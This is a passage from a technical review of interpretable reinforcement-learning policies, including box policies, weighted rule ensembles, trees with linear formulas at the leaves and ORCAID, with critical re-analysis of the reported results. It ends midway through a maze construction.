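Any group of patients defines a candidate box, the smallest one that contains them all, so n patients give up to 2ⁿ candidates. Tschernutter and colleagues choose among these by solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each box and a limit on the number of boxes. Their algorithm starts with a few boxes and finds the best combination. It then searches for a missing box that would improve the solution, adds it and solves again. If the solution uses a fraction of a box, the algorithm splits the problem into one version that must include that box and one that must leave it out.

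This procedure is guaranteed to find the best set of boxes for the data if it runs to completion, whereas building a list rule by rule has no such guarantee. Tschernutter and colleagues stopped it after 50 rounds in their experiments. Finding the next box is NP-hard, but the program could do it with data from about 1,000 patients.

They also let doctors choose how much benefit to patients they would give up for a shorter, more readable policy. In a study of HIV patients, the outcome was the increase in a type of immune cell. A doctor who sets the penalty at 25 per rule accepts an average loss of up to 25 cells per cubic millimetre for each rule removed from the policy.

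### Boxes against lists

Tschernutter and colleagues compared boxes with linear policies, decision lists built by the method of Zhang and colleagues, trees and neural networks. Each experiment involves a single decision, so the experiments test what the policy classes can represent and how well the programs search, but not how errors build up over an episode.

In the main simulation, the boxes did better than every other readable policy, and with enough boxes they matched the neural network. Lists and trees were only slightly better than a linear policy. Tschernutter and colleagues connect the boxes' advantage to their theorem that enough boxes can approximate practically any policy, and say that the competing methods have no such guarantee. But a list can copy any set of boxes by turning each box into a rule with the same action and adding a default, so the boxes' lack of order can't explain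 the gap.

The number of features per rule is a better explanation. In the simulation, the treatment helps when one or three of four features are negative. Eight boxes can represent this pattern exactly, but each must restrict all four features, and the lists could test only two per rule. Any group such a rule selects contains equal numbers of patients who benefit and patients who don't, so no first rule improves on chance (derived here). A tree of depth four could represent the pattern, but if a program grows the tree one split at a time, no first split scores better than another.

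Another simulation used the same design with two features instead of four, which makes the problem an exclusive-or that two-condition rules can represent. The boxes no longer beat the lists there. Tschernutter and colleagues attribute this to their search for lists trying all possible rules at each step, while the search for boxes stopped early.

In their simplest simulation, a single curved boundary in two dimensions separates the patients who should get the treatment from the rest. A linear policy performed well, and using more than three boxes didn't help, which they attribute to overfitting.

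### Adding rules up

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, drop the order in another way. Each action has its own set of rules, and each rule has a weight. The value of an action in a state is

Q(s, a) = sum of the weights of all rules for a that apply in s

and the policy takes the action with the highest value. If every rule tested one feature, this would be a GAM made of steps, and with two features per rule it would be a GA2M. Some rules in their Blackjack policy combine three: the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The form therefore lies between a list and an additive model, with the conditions of one and the arithmetic of the other.

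Yang and colleagues train the rules by Q-learning, without an expert. The program stores past transitions and uses its current rules to estimate the value of the next state, as a deep Q-network does. It keeps the number of rules fixed. In each update, it removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights, adds the rule that best reduces the remaining error and recalculates the weights again. It stops when replacing a rule no longer helps.

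They tested policies with ten rules per action on seven small tasks, including Blackjack, where the rules tied for the best score. The table shows average returns on the other six. In the Postman tasks, which Yang and colleagues designed, an agent collects and delivers items on a grid.

| Task | Weighted rules | Table of Q-values | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −150.40 |
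| Cliff Walking | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 | −101.31 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | −64.14 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 | 24.52 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 | −58.11 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | −91.58 |

Yang and colleagues claim that the rules match or exceed standard methods. The rules come close to the best score on most of these tasks, but on Taxi they fall 32 points short of a table of Q-values, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the fixed number of rules. The network trained with PPO was probably poorly tuned, because it did very badly on Cliff Walking, which three other methods solved equally well. All the tasks are small enough for a table to do about as well as the rules or better, so the results don't show whether ten rules per action would be enough for a walking robot. The comparison includes neither a linear policy nor a decision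 list.

Adding weights removes the dependence on earlier rules, but as with the weights of a linear policy, a reader still can't interpret one rule by itself. Suppose a Blackjack player holds 20 without a usable ace and the dealer shows a 9. One rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of sticking (taking no more cards). By itself, this rule seems to favor taking another card, which would almost certainly lose the hand. But another rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking, and a third subtracts 0.769 from the value of taking a card. From these three rules alone, the totals are −0.189 for sticking and −0.769 for taking a card, so the policy sticks.

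Yang and colleagues make this mistake themselves. For a hand of 20 that includes an ace, they read the −0.538 as a sign that another card might be better, without adding up the rules for taking one.

Using more rules means there is more to add up, but it does not reliably improve the policy. Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 rules per action on Mountain Car. Policies with ten rules per action earned the highest return, and Yang and colleagues suspect that larger sets overfit. The car reached the flag most often with 50 rules per action, or 150 in total. By comparison, the linear policy that Kohler and colleagues printed for the same task has nine numbers.

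## Can rules that choose among several linear policies do better than either alone?

Linear policies and rules have complementary weaknesses. A linear policy can't take the same action in two disconnected parts of the state space, while a list of one-feature rules needs many steps to follow a sloped boundary or adjust an action gradually. A policy can combine the two by using rules to divide the states into regions and giving each region its own small linear policy. This is the main alternative to giving up linear formulas.

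### One test and two formulas

Take again the vehicle that makes one sideways move and crashes if it ends within 0.5 of an obstacle's centre. Its offset x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose the expert now steers to exactly 1 unit from the centre, on whichever side the vehicle already is:

if x ≥ 0, a = 1 − x; otherwise a = −1 − x

The combined policy moves the vehicle 0.8 to the right from an offset of 0.2, and 0.8 to the left from −0.2. The linear policy that copies it with the smallest squared error across all offsets is a = 0.5x. This takes the vehicle from x to 1.5x, which causes a crash from a third of all offsets. Two rules with fixed moves, 1 to the right or 1 to the left, avoid every crash but can leave the vehicle at any offset between 1 and 2 units on either side. If the vehicle must end within 0.05 of the right place, each fixed-move rule can cover only a tenth of a unit,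 so the list needs 20 rules (calculated for this report), whereas the combined policy needs one test and two short formulas.

An additive policy could also copy this expert, because the state has only one feature. Now add a crosswind that pushes the vehicle by w on the right-hand side, while a wall shelters the left. The formula on the right becomes 1 − x − w, and the one on the left stays the same. The effect of the wind now depends on the offset, and no sum of separate curves can reproduce that interaction. The combined policy can reproduce it by adding a single term, −w, to its right-hand formula.

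### Limiting the number of pieces

Networks built from rectifier units, which pass on positive sums and output zero for negative ones, also consist of linear pieces. As long as the same units are active, the output is a weighted sum of the state features. The number of pieces is a problem, because one layer of 64 units can divide Mountain Car's two-feature state space into as many as 2,081 regions, and HalfCheetah's 17-feature space into more than a quadrillion (calculated for this report).

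In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) present HyperCombinator, a neural architecture that lets the designer directly limit the number of linear sub-policies. Each sub-policy is linear in features with clear meanings, so a reader can inspect the formula behind a decision without a separate explanation model. Wabartha and Pineau found a trade-off between interpretability and performance on control and navigation tasks.

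A reader has to know both the formulas and where each one applies, and a cap on the number of formulas limits only the first. Two formulas are easy to read, but the border between their regions can have almost any shape if a network assigns states to them, whereas a tree keeps the border simple.

### Trees with formulas at the leaves

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced interpretable continuous control trees. Each internal node tests one feature against a threshold, and each leaf holds a linear formula for every component of the action. The designer sets the number of leaves and the number of features each formula may use.

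The trees learn directly from reward, using soft actor-critic. Silva and colleagues hardened their soft tests only after training, but Paleja and colleagues make every test hard from the start and use the soft version only to compute weight updates. If a soft test gives 0.95, the tree treats it as 1 and follows a single branch, but the training program computes the update as though the output had been 0.95. The policy that collects reward during training is therefore the one people will read.

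On Lunar Lander, a soft tree with eight leaves and a formula at each scored 289.0, but −126.6 once its soft tests were replaced with hard ones. A tree of the same size trained with hard tests throughout scored 300.5. The losses that Silva and colleagues reported on this task therefore came largely from the training method.

The table gives average returns over five training runs. In Lane Keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. In the last three tasks, it controls one vehicle among simulated human drivers and has to keep the traffic flowing.

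| Policy | Inverted Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane Keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant actions, copied with DAgger | 776.6 | 184.7 | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Constant actions, trained on reward | 984.0 | 192.4 | 374.2 | 120.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,003.8 |
| Formulas with two features | 1,000.0 | 258.4 | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
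| Formulas with all features | 1,000.0 | 300.5 | 476.6 | 120.7 | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
| Best of three networks | 1,000.0 | 298.5 | 478.2 | 121.8 | 1,239.5 | 1,104.3 |

Among the trees trained on reward, those with two-feature formulas beat those with constant actions on every task, clearly so on Lunar Lander and Lane Keeping. On Figure-8, however, a tree with constant actions that was trained to copy a network did best, and formulas with all features did worse than formulas with two. A formula that can use every feature can represent anything a two-feature formula can, so the trees with all-feature formulas were probably harder to train.

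Paleja and colleagues claim that their trees outperform networks by up to 33 per cent. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the tree with the average of three network sizes, two of which did badly. Against the best of the three, the advantage is 3 per cent (calculated here). The comparison also leaves out a tree with a single leaf, which would be an ordinary linear policy, so it doesn't show how much the tree's tests improve performance over a linear formula alone.

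### More features or more regions

Designers can add parameters to the trees by lengthening the formulas or by adding regions, one per leaf. Paleja and colleagues compared the two on Lunar Lander, where a return of 200 counts as success. With eight leaves, the return rose from 190.1 with one feature per formula to 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. With two features per formula, increasing the number of leaves from 2 to 32 improved the return only slightly.

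A tree with constant actions needed 32 leaves and 157 parameters to reach a score of 192.4, while one with two-feature linear formulas reached 258.4 with eight leaves and 101 parameters. On this task at least, giving each leaf a linear formula improved performance more than adding more leaves.

The designer must choose the number of leaves in advance, and the trees are symmetrical, so every path has the same number of tests. Hellouin de Menibus (2025), in a bachelor's thesis on a tree method without this restriction, argues that fixed structures make policies unnecessarily complex.

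Paleja and colleagues also simulated a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where a car joins the highway from one ramp and leaves by another. The simulation's state has 19 features, mostly the distances and speeds of surrounding vehicles.

| Policy | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes in ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 feature | 15 | 878.7 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 features | 23 | 899.7 | 7 |
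| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 feature | 33 | 858.6 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 features | 49 | 910.9 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 feature | 69 | 871.8 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907.1 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901.3 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897.1 | 3 |

The best tree matches the medium network with 94 per cent fewer parameters. The trees' returns differ by only 6 per cent, but their unsafe lane changes range from 0 to 30, so choosing by return alone could easily yield a dangerous tree. The number of unsafe lane changes also rises and falls as the trees grow, which suggests that chance in training or in the ten test episodes partly explains the differences.

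### Linear model U-trees

Other methods fit the linear pieces to an existing expert. In 2018 a group led by Guiliang Liu proposed linear model U-trees, which copy a network's Q-values. Each action has its own tree, each leaf predicts that action's value with a linear formula, and the policy takes the action with the highest predicted value. Green and Sheppard report in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* that Liu's group found the trees' predictions competitive but that the network still played better.

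The learning program adjusts a leaf's formula by gradient descent. If the error doesn't fall enough, it splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance in Q-values on the two sides. This criterion doesn't account for the formulas that will go into the new leaves. Suppose the Q-value to copy is |x|, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. A split at 0 would let two linear formulas fit it perfectly, but it removes no variance because the average of |x| is the same on both sides. The program instead splits at 0.62 or −0.62 (calculated for this report), which leaves the bend at 0 inside the larger region. The tree then needs further splits, and its reader sees a threshold where the slope doesn't change.

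Green and Sheppard tested the trees on Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which a two-link chain has to swing up to a target height. They tried removing leaves that made worse predictions on new data than a common ancestor did. This pruning brought the predicted values closer to the network's or made little difference, but it had mixed effects on play, which depends only on how the values rank the actions.

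They also trained two networks per task to the same target return, one for longer than the other, and measured how robust each was to noisy observations. The tree usually played better when it copied the more robust network. A copy makes small errors of its own, and a policy that tolerates noise probably tolerates these too.

Using a separate tree for each action makes a policy harder to read. With three actions and ten leaves per tree, a reader has to find one leaf in each tree and compare the three formulas. There are up to 1,000 combinations of leaves (calculated here), though many may never occur because the regions those leaves cover don't overlap.

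### ORCAID: slanted rules for continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, choose each split with the formulas in mind and allow it to be slanted, which means that a condition can compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. The method works as follows:

1. Run the expert and group the states it visits into clusters. Sample new states around the cluster centres, so that frequently visited states don't dominate, and ask the expert for its action in each.
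2. Search for the slanted cut that leaves the smallest squared error once each side has its own linear regression. Repeat within each part.
3. Drop features that hardly affect the fit, merge neighbouring regions that one formula fits about as well, and simplify the conditions.
4. Run the resulting policy, add states in which its action differs strongly from the expert's, and refit.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other kinds of surrogate on nine tasks. Cubist, an older program, also learns rules with linear formulas, but each of its conditions tests only one feature. RuleFit turns rules into yes-or-no features and adds them to a single linear model. The third is an ordinary decision tree with constant actions. All of them used a version of DAgger. Each cell gives the surrogate's return as a share of the expert's, followed by the surrogate's size, measured as the number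 of numerical values and conditions in the model.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 97%, 49 | 99%, 185 | 82%, 61 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 95%, 250 | 93%, 1,625 | 60%, 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 88%, 1,161 | 39%, 4,099 | 79%, 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 19 | 82%, 27 | 85%, 848 | 78%, 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 146 | 69%, 1,595 | 5%, 4,147 | 7%, 94 |
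| Reacher | 80%, 457 | 81%, 4,820 | 56%, 3,328 | 42%, 212 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 101%, 2,761 | 95%, 2,384 | 87%, 109 |
| Hopper | 89%, 720 | 86%, 850 | 17%, 4,238 | 85%, 287 |
| HalfCheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 85%, 7,500 | 47%, 6,032 | 46%, 721 |

ORCAID's policies are smaller than Cubist's in every row, but part of the gap comes from how the model sizes were chosen. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues enlarged each surrogate until its error on test data stopped improving, and a bigger Cubist model often fits a little better without earning much more. On Swimmer, ten Cubist rules with a total size of 200 earned 95 per cent, while ORCAID needed a size of 460 to earn the same. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, smaller Cubist models roughly matched ORCAID in both return and size. ORCAID's advantage is clear on Pendulum, Lunar Lander, Reacher and the double pendulum, where small errors soon topple the poles.

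The size measure also overstates the size of decision trees, because it counts every feature in the state for each leaf, even though each test uses only one. A tree with eight leaves on Mountain Car counts as 40, whereas Paleja and colleagues' formula would give 22. The conclusion still holds under their formula, since the tree for Pendulum would have at least 373 parameters, compared with 59 for ORCAID (calculated here).

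### Against one formula and against constants

For four tasks in the same experiments, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also report results for a Cubist model with only one rule, which is a single linear formula. The table compares it with ORCAID policies of increasing depth to help show whether combining rules with linear policies does better than either alone. As before, each entry gives the share of return, then the size.

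| Policy | Mountain Car | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 32%, 3 | 47%, 4 | 42%, 14 | 101%, 4 |
| ORCAID, two regions | 55%, 10 | 65%, 13 | 38%, 27 | 92%, 13 |
| ORCAID, up to four regions | 91%, 18 | 88%, 32 | 49%, 63 | 84%, 19 |
| ORCAID, up to eight regions | 98%, 24 | 92%, 59 | 72%, 141 | 84%, 25 |

On Mountain Car and Pendulum, splitting the states into a handful of regions recovers most of the return that the single formula loses relative to the expert. Lunar Lander needs more regions, and the first split does not improve return. On Inverted Pendulum, where the policy only has to keep a pole upright, the single formula is as good as the expert, so splitting the states adds parameters but does not improve return.

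In the other test, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues kept the slanted regions but replaced the formula in each with a constant action. On Pendulum, four levels of splits with constants reached 85 per cent with a size of 121, while two levels with formulas reached 88 per cent with a size of 32. On Swimmer, constants reached 88 per cent with a size of 150, and formulas reached 90 per cent with a size of 62. Combining slanted regions with formulas therefore beats using constant actions on both tasks, and beats a single formula on three of four tasks.

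However, these comparisons are between copies. Linear policies can work on Mountain Car despite the single formula's 32 per cent, since the one that Kohler and colleagues printed pumps the car back and forth as it should. The robot results need even more caution. Mania and colleagues used random search to find a linear policy for Hopper, with 36 numbers, that outscored a standard network. ORCAID's copy of a Hopper expert has a size of 720 and falls 11 per cent short of that expert. The two studies used different experts and versions of the task, and none of these experiments compared a reward-trained linear policy with a split one.

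### Weights that depend on a patient's history

Contextualised policy recovery, a method by Deuschel and colleagues for modelling doctors' decisions, uses a neural network instead of regions. At each visit, the network sets the weights on the patient's current measurements according to the patient's history, and the probability of a treatment depends on the weighted sum. In an invented example, the weight on body temperature might be 0.8 for a new patient and 0.2 after a course of antibiotics.

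A doctor can read each formula and see that fever now counts for less, but can't see how the network derived the weights from the patient's history. Two patients with identical measurements today can get different predictions for reasons that lie entirely inside the network. Someone could collect many histories and look for patterns in the weights, but that would be a post-hoc explanation of the network and might be inaccurate. The time-varying policies of Xie and colleagues also change their weights constantly, but the time step determines the matrix, so a reader can look up every matrix in advance.

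### Examples in place of conditions

Akrour and colleagues doubted that anyone could read a linear policy over many features. Their policy instead describes regions with a few prototype states, each with one constant action, and compares the current state with all of them. An earlier paper, *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, combined state clusters with a small number of linear policies and reported returns that matched deep reinforcement learning.

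The prototypes come from states that the agent visited. When the program instead adjusted them freely by gradient descent, they became much harder to interpret. Ten prototypes were enough for a simulated four-legged ant with 28 state features to walk.

Akrour and colleagues compare the policy to a series of statements of the form "if the state is close to this example, take this action". In fact it blends the actions. Each prototype gets a weight wᵢ that shrinks with its distance from the current state, and its share of the action is

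wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K + 1)

The 1 is the weight of a default action of zero. Suppose two prototypes have weights 0.9 and 0.3 and actions 1 and −1. Their shares are 0.41 and 0.14, the default gets the remaining 0.45, and the policy outputs 0.27, an action that neither prototype contains. When the default's share is close to 1, the reader knows that the state is unlike any of the prototypes.

Ten prototypes for the ant, each with a weight parameter and an action for each of the eight motors, require 370 numbers, compared with 232 for a plain linear policy (both figures calculated for this report). If the prototypes are easier to read, it must be because people can picture a posture more easily than a row of weights.

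### Finding the piece that applies

ORCAID's two-rule policy for Mountain Car shows where the reading effort goes. With position x and velocity v scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formulas are

rule 1: 0.8x + 0.4

rule 2: 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so rule 1 pushes right and rule 2 pushes left. The conditions determine all the interesting behaviour, such as when to back up the left slope. Rule 1 applies if any of three slanted conditions holds, and rule 2 applies if none does. The formulas account for five of the policy's total size of 16, and the conditions for the other 11. Merging regions reduced the number of formulas, but readers now have to assemble one region from three overlapping parts.

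When a policy uses more features, even its designers can misread its linear pieces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present a two-region policy for Swimmer, a chain of links that moves by turning two joints. The first region applies when a weighted sum of five features exceeds 0.4. They write that both torques are positive there, as the swimmer generates thrust. But when the second joint's angle is 0.7 and every other feature is 0.5, the middle of its scaled range, the weighted sum is 0.49, so the region applies, and the formula for the first torque gives −0.66 (calculated for this report). A reader has to add up seven weighted features and a constant to find the torque's sign.

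The regions are still useful for probing the expert. Because Swimmer is symmetrical, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored regions from the copy and used each region's formula in its mirror image, overriding the network. If the return rose, the network had failed to learn the symmetry. The method uncovered a weakness in 61 per cent of the tests on Swimmer and improved the return by up to 4.2 per cent. Ordinary trees did nearly as well, uncovering a weakness in 56 per cent of the tests and improving the return by up to 3.3 per cent.

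Lopez-Miguel and colleagues assessed interpretability by model size and by ratings from six language models. The ratings favored ORCAID over decision trees on seven of the nine tasks and were evenly split on the other two. The language models mostly praised the small number of regions and parameters, so their ratings add little to the size comparison. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of human readers for future work.

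One-feature tests make the border easier to follow. In a Lunar Lander tree from Paleja and colleagues, one leaf sets the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5 if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. Each leaf covers a box, and a linear formula takes its highest and lowest values at the corners of a box, so an engineer can calculate that this leaf's output stays between −1.48 and 0.48 for angles between −0.1 and 0.1. Paleja and colleagues show that the time to check a whole tree this way grows only in proportion to its number of nodes and features.

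Such a check covers single decisions but not the effects of switching between leaves. Suppose one formula moves the state 0.3 to the right whenever it is below 0, and another moves it 0.1 to the left whenever it is at or above 0. Starting from −0.1, the state goes to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and back to −0.1. It keeps repeating this cycle, although either formula read alone suggests steady movement in one direction. At 50 decisions a second, the policy changes formula 25 times a second, which could wear out a motor on a real machine. The parameter count would be the same if the policy switched only once in an episode.

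## Do direct comparisons show a trade-off between readability and return?

Most of the experiments so far compare one readable policy class with a neural network, using tasks and measures that suit that class. Measuring how readability affects return requires fitting several classes to the same experts and scoring them all in the same way. A few groups have done this, and found that the more readable policy sometimes has a lower return, often has about the same return, and occasionally has a higher one.

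### Forty thousand copies

In the largest comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled neural experts into linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, about 40,000 surrogates in all. An oblique tree can test a combination of features at each node, like the slanted conditions in ORCAID.

Asking people to read 40,000 policies was impractical, so Kohler and colleagues used the time a computer needs to work out one action and the size of the program as stand-ins for readability. They first rewrote every policy as plain sequential code, because otherwise the timings would mostly reflect the software libraries used. A numerical library multiplies a whole matrix in one optimised call, so a network with hundreds of weights can seem about as quick as a formula with a dozen. When the code runs one operation at a time, a policy with more steps for a person to follow also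 takes longer to run.

The results differed across three of the tasks. On Lunar Lander, the surrogates could become more readable up to a point without losing return, and a small network offered the best combination of readability and return. On Pong, a tree offered the best combination, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. On Seaquest, which has 180 features, no surrogate solved the game. Kohler and colleagues conclude that no policy class gives the best trade-off on every task, and that more readability doesn't necessarily lower return and can even raise it.

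The Pong result is the most surprising and has at least two possible explanations. A simple copy is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data, so it may perform better in new states. Trees and networks also learn by different algorithms, and if the less readable policies were mostly networks that had trained badly, the result is weak evidence about readability itself. The Seaquest result is ambiguous too, because a surrogate can fail there if its class is too limited, if it has too little data or if its errors compound over an episode.

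In an earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) reported that compact tree programs matched their neural experts across a diverse set of tasks. The larger comparison supports a weaker claim, that trees are the best choice on some tasks.

### What seconds and bytes measure

Time and size correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability, and they can give very different comparisons of the same policies. A linear policy for Seaquest needs 3,240 multiplications per decision, while a full tree ten tests deep needs ten comparisons, so the tree is better on time by a factor of more than 300. The two are nearly equal in size, since the linear policy has 3,258 numbers and the tree has 3,070 entries, counting a feature and a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf (calculated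 here).

Neither proxy reflects how hard each operation is for a person. A computer compares two numbers about as fast as it multiplies them, but a person sees at once that 0.58 is more than 0.05 and needs paper for 0.676 × 0.021. The time proxy therefore understates how hard arithmetic is for a reader. It can also overstate the effort, because a reader can often see that a term is too small to matter and skip it, while the program still computes it.

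Program size can increase when a program becomes easier to read. Replacing "s[2]" with "horizontal_velocity", for example, adds 15 bytes at every use. Size also doesn't reflect how easy the numbers in a policy are to interpret. A network for Lunar Lander with two hidden layers of four units has 76 numbers, the same as a tree with 26 leaves (calculated here). A reader can put each of the tree's tests into words, such as "falling faster than 0.1", but the network's second layer combines four quantities that have no names. A small network that scores well on both proxies, as on Lunar Lander, may therefore still be hard to explain.

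Kohler and colleagues report that their method leads to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. This agreement supports using the proxies to rank whole classes of policies. It gives weaker support for using them to choose between two policies of similar size, where feature names and the layout of the rules may matter more than the number of bytes. The proxies are probably good enough for screening thousands of candidates.

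### Trees, linear regression and logistic regression

In a second line of work on the same agents, Qian and Zhao kept SILVER's boundary points but labelled each one with the action the network would take there. They then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled points as surrogates for the agents.

The tests used two Atari games, MsPacman, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. A separate part of the network had condensed the screen into 16 numbers, which served as the features. The method yields one boundary point per pair of actions, so 36 in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. A logistic regression needs 17 parameters per action, or 153 in MsPacman and 306 in RoadRunner (calculated here). The regression therefore had about four times as many parameters as boundary points to train on in MsPacman and twice as many in RoadRunner, and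 every boundary point came from a state where the network was nearly undecided.

The results were erratic, as expected with so little data. For the PPO agent in MsPacman, the tree slightly outperformed the network and both regressions did noticeably worse. For the DQN agent in the same game, logistic regression beat the tree. For PPO in RoadRunner, all three surrogates performed about equally and did worse than the network.

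*ReShap*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, drops the boundary points and trains the surrogates on every state that the network visits in its recorded episodes. Shapley values now only help to describe the network. The surrogates are fitted by plain behavioural cloning, which is exposed to compounding errors. The paper also adds Lunar Lander, whose eight features are physical quantities such as speed and angle. The table gives each surrogate's return as a share of the network's.

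| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

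The table leaves out the A2C agents in the two Atari games because they took the same action in every state, so any surrogate could copy them perfectly. The PPO agent in MsPacman was only slightly more varied. Its surrogates choose among only four of the nine actions, which must have made copying easier.

Trees clearly outperform logistic regression in MsPacman, and neither dominates elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't hold readability constant. The trees printed in *ReShap* stop at a depth of three, while the returns in the table come from full, unpruned trees. In the printed tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman, one leaf covers 76,141 recorded states, 242 of which call for a different action from the leaf's. The full tree can keep splitting to separate those exceptions. The table therefore shows the returns possible with trees of unrestricted size, but a person could read only the smaller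 trees.

The printed Atari trees are hard to interpret because they use tests such as "feature 13 ≤ 0.81", and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. *ReShap* had a language model explain one decision in plain words, but the explanation mostly repeated which thresholds the features had crossed. On Lunar Lander, the same kind of tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02, a rule that an engineer can understand and dispute.

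### Action numbers are not a scale

Linear regression comes last in every row of the table and fails badly on Lunar Lander. Logistic regression is also a linear policy, with one weighted sum per action, and it kept 99.1 per cent of the PPO agent's return on Lunar Lander using 36 numbers. Linear regression's poor results are therefore not evidence against linear policies in general.

Linear regression has a different target, the number the simulator assigns to each action: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. It predicts this number with a single weighted sum and rounds the result. It therefore treats the main engine as halfway between the left and right ones, and in a state where left and right are equally likely, it predicts 2, the main engine.

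The formula that *ReShap* prints for the PPO agent can choose the wrong engine when the lander is falling fast. For a lander that is sinking slowly, with a vertical velocity of −0.17, the weighted sum is 2.02 and the policy correctly fires the main engine. The weight on vertical velocity is −2.69, so the sum rises as the lander falls faster. If everything else stays the same, the sum passes 2.5 at a velocity of about −0.35 (calculated here), and the policy switches from the main engine to the right one. At −0.5 the sum is 2.91, so the policy pushes the lander sideways when it most needs braking.

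Rounding divides the state space into parallel bands, with band 2 always between bands 1 and 3. The scores cz − c²/2, used earlier to pick the force nearest to a target z, give the same action as rounding when c is the action number. A rounded regression is therefore also a linear policy, but it has nine free numbers and its boundaries must stay parallel. Renumbering the actions would produce a different policy for the same game.

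Treating action numbers as quantities does no harm with two actions, since there is only one boundary between them. In CartPole, linear formulas from *ReShap* performed about as well as SILVER's. It can also work when the numbers form a scale, as with "push left", "don't push" and "push right" in Mountain Car. But in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, averaging actions 4 and 12 gives action 8, which may be unrelated to both. *ReShap* calls this kind of regression "ill-posed", so its ranking of linear regression as the weakest surrogate mostly reflects how the actions were encoded.

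### The closer copy can earn less

On Lunar Lander, the tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0 per cent of states, and logistic regression did so in 73.0 per cent. However, the tree achieved only 45.6 per cent of the agent's return, while logistic regression achieved 198.4 per cent.

The agent's own quality explains part of this. The best policies in the experiments of Paleja and colleagues scored about 300 on Lunar Lander, so an agent whose copy earned nearly twice its score probably scored no more than about 150 (calculated here). A score of 200 counts as success. Copying a failing agent more exactly is no advantage, and a smooth linear policy may have left out some of the agent's worst actions. The tree's errors may also have come at more dangerous moments.

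The percentages exaggerate the contrast, though, because zero has no special meaning on Lunar Lander's scale and dividing by a small return produces a large percentage. A rise from 50 to 99 appears as 198 per cent, and so does a rise from 150 to 297, although only the second policy lands the craft reliably. The −1,471 per cent in the table has the same problem. Raw returns would have been more informative.

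Qian and Zhao found similar reversals. In MsPacman, a logistic regression chose the same action as its PPO agent in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. A tree in RoadRunner matched its DQN agent's actions in only 54.7 per cent of states, yet scored slightly more than the agent. Some of RoadRunner's 18 actions may have the same effect at a given moment, which would make many of the disagreements harmless.

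*ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is sensible if the surrogate will replace the network. But if it is meant to explain the network, achieving twice the network's return is a warning sign, because the formula then describes a better policy than the one the network follows.

### Mazes without a trade-off

All these comparisons depend on which policies the researchers managed to train. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) instead proved that, for one family of tasks, a readable policy exists without any loss of return.

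Their mazes contain k rectangular obstacles on a grid, with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one square at a time, each move costs 1, and it wants to reach the goal as cheaply as possible. In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the maze into rectangles, and each rectangle is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
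2. Treat the points where lines cross as the only places that matter, and compute the shortest route from each of these corners to the goal with a standard algorithm.
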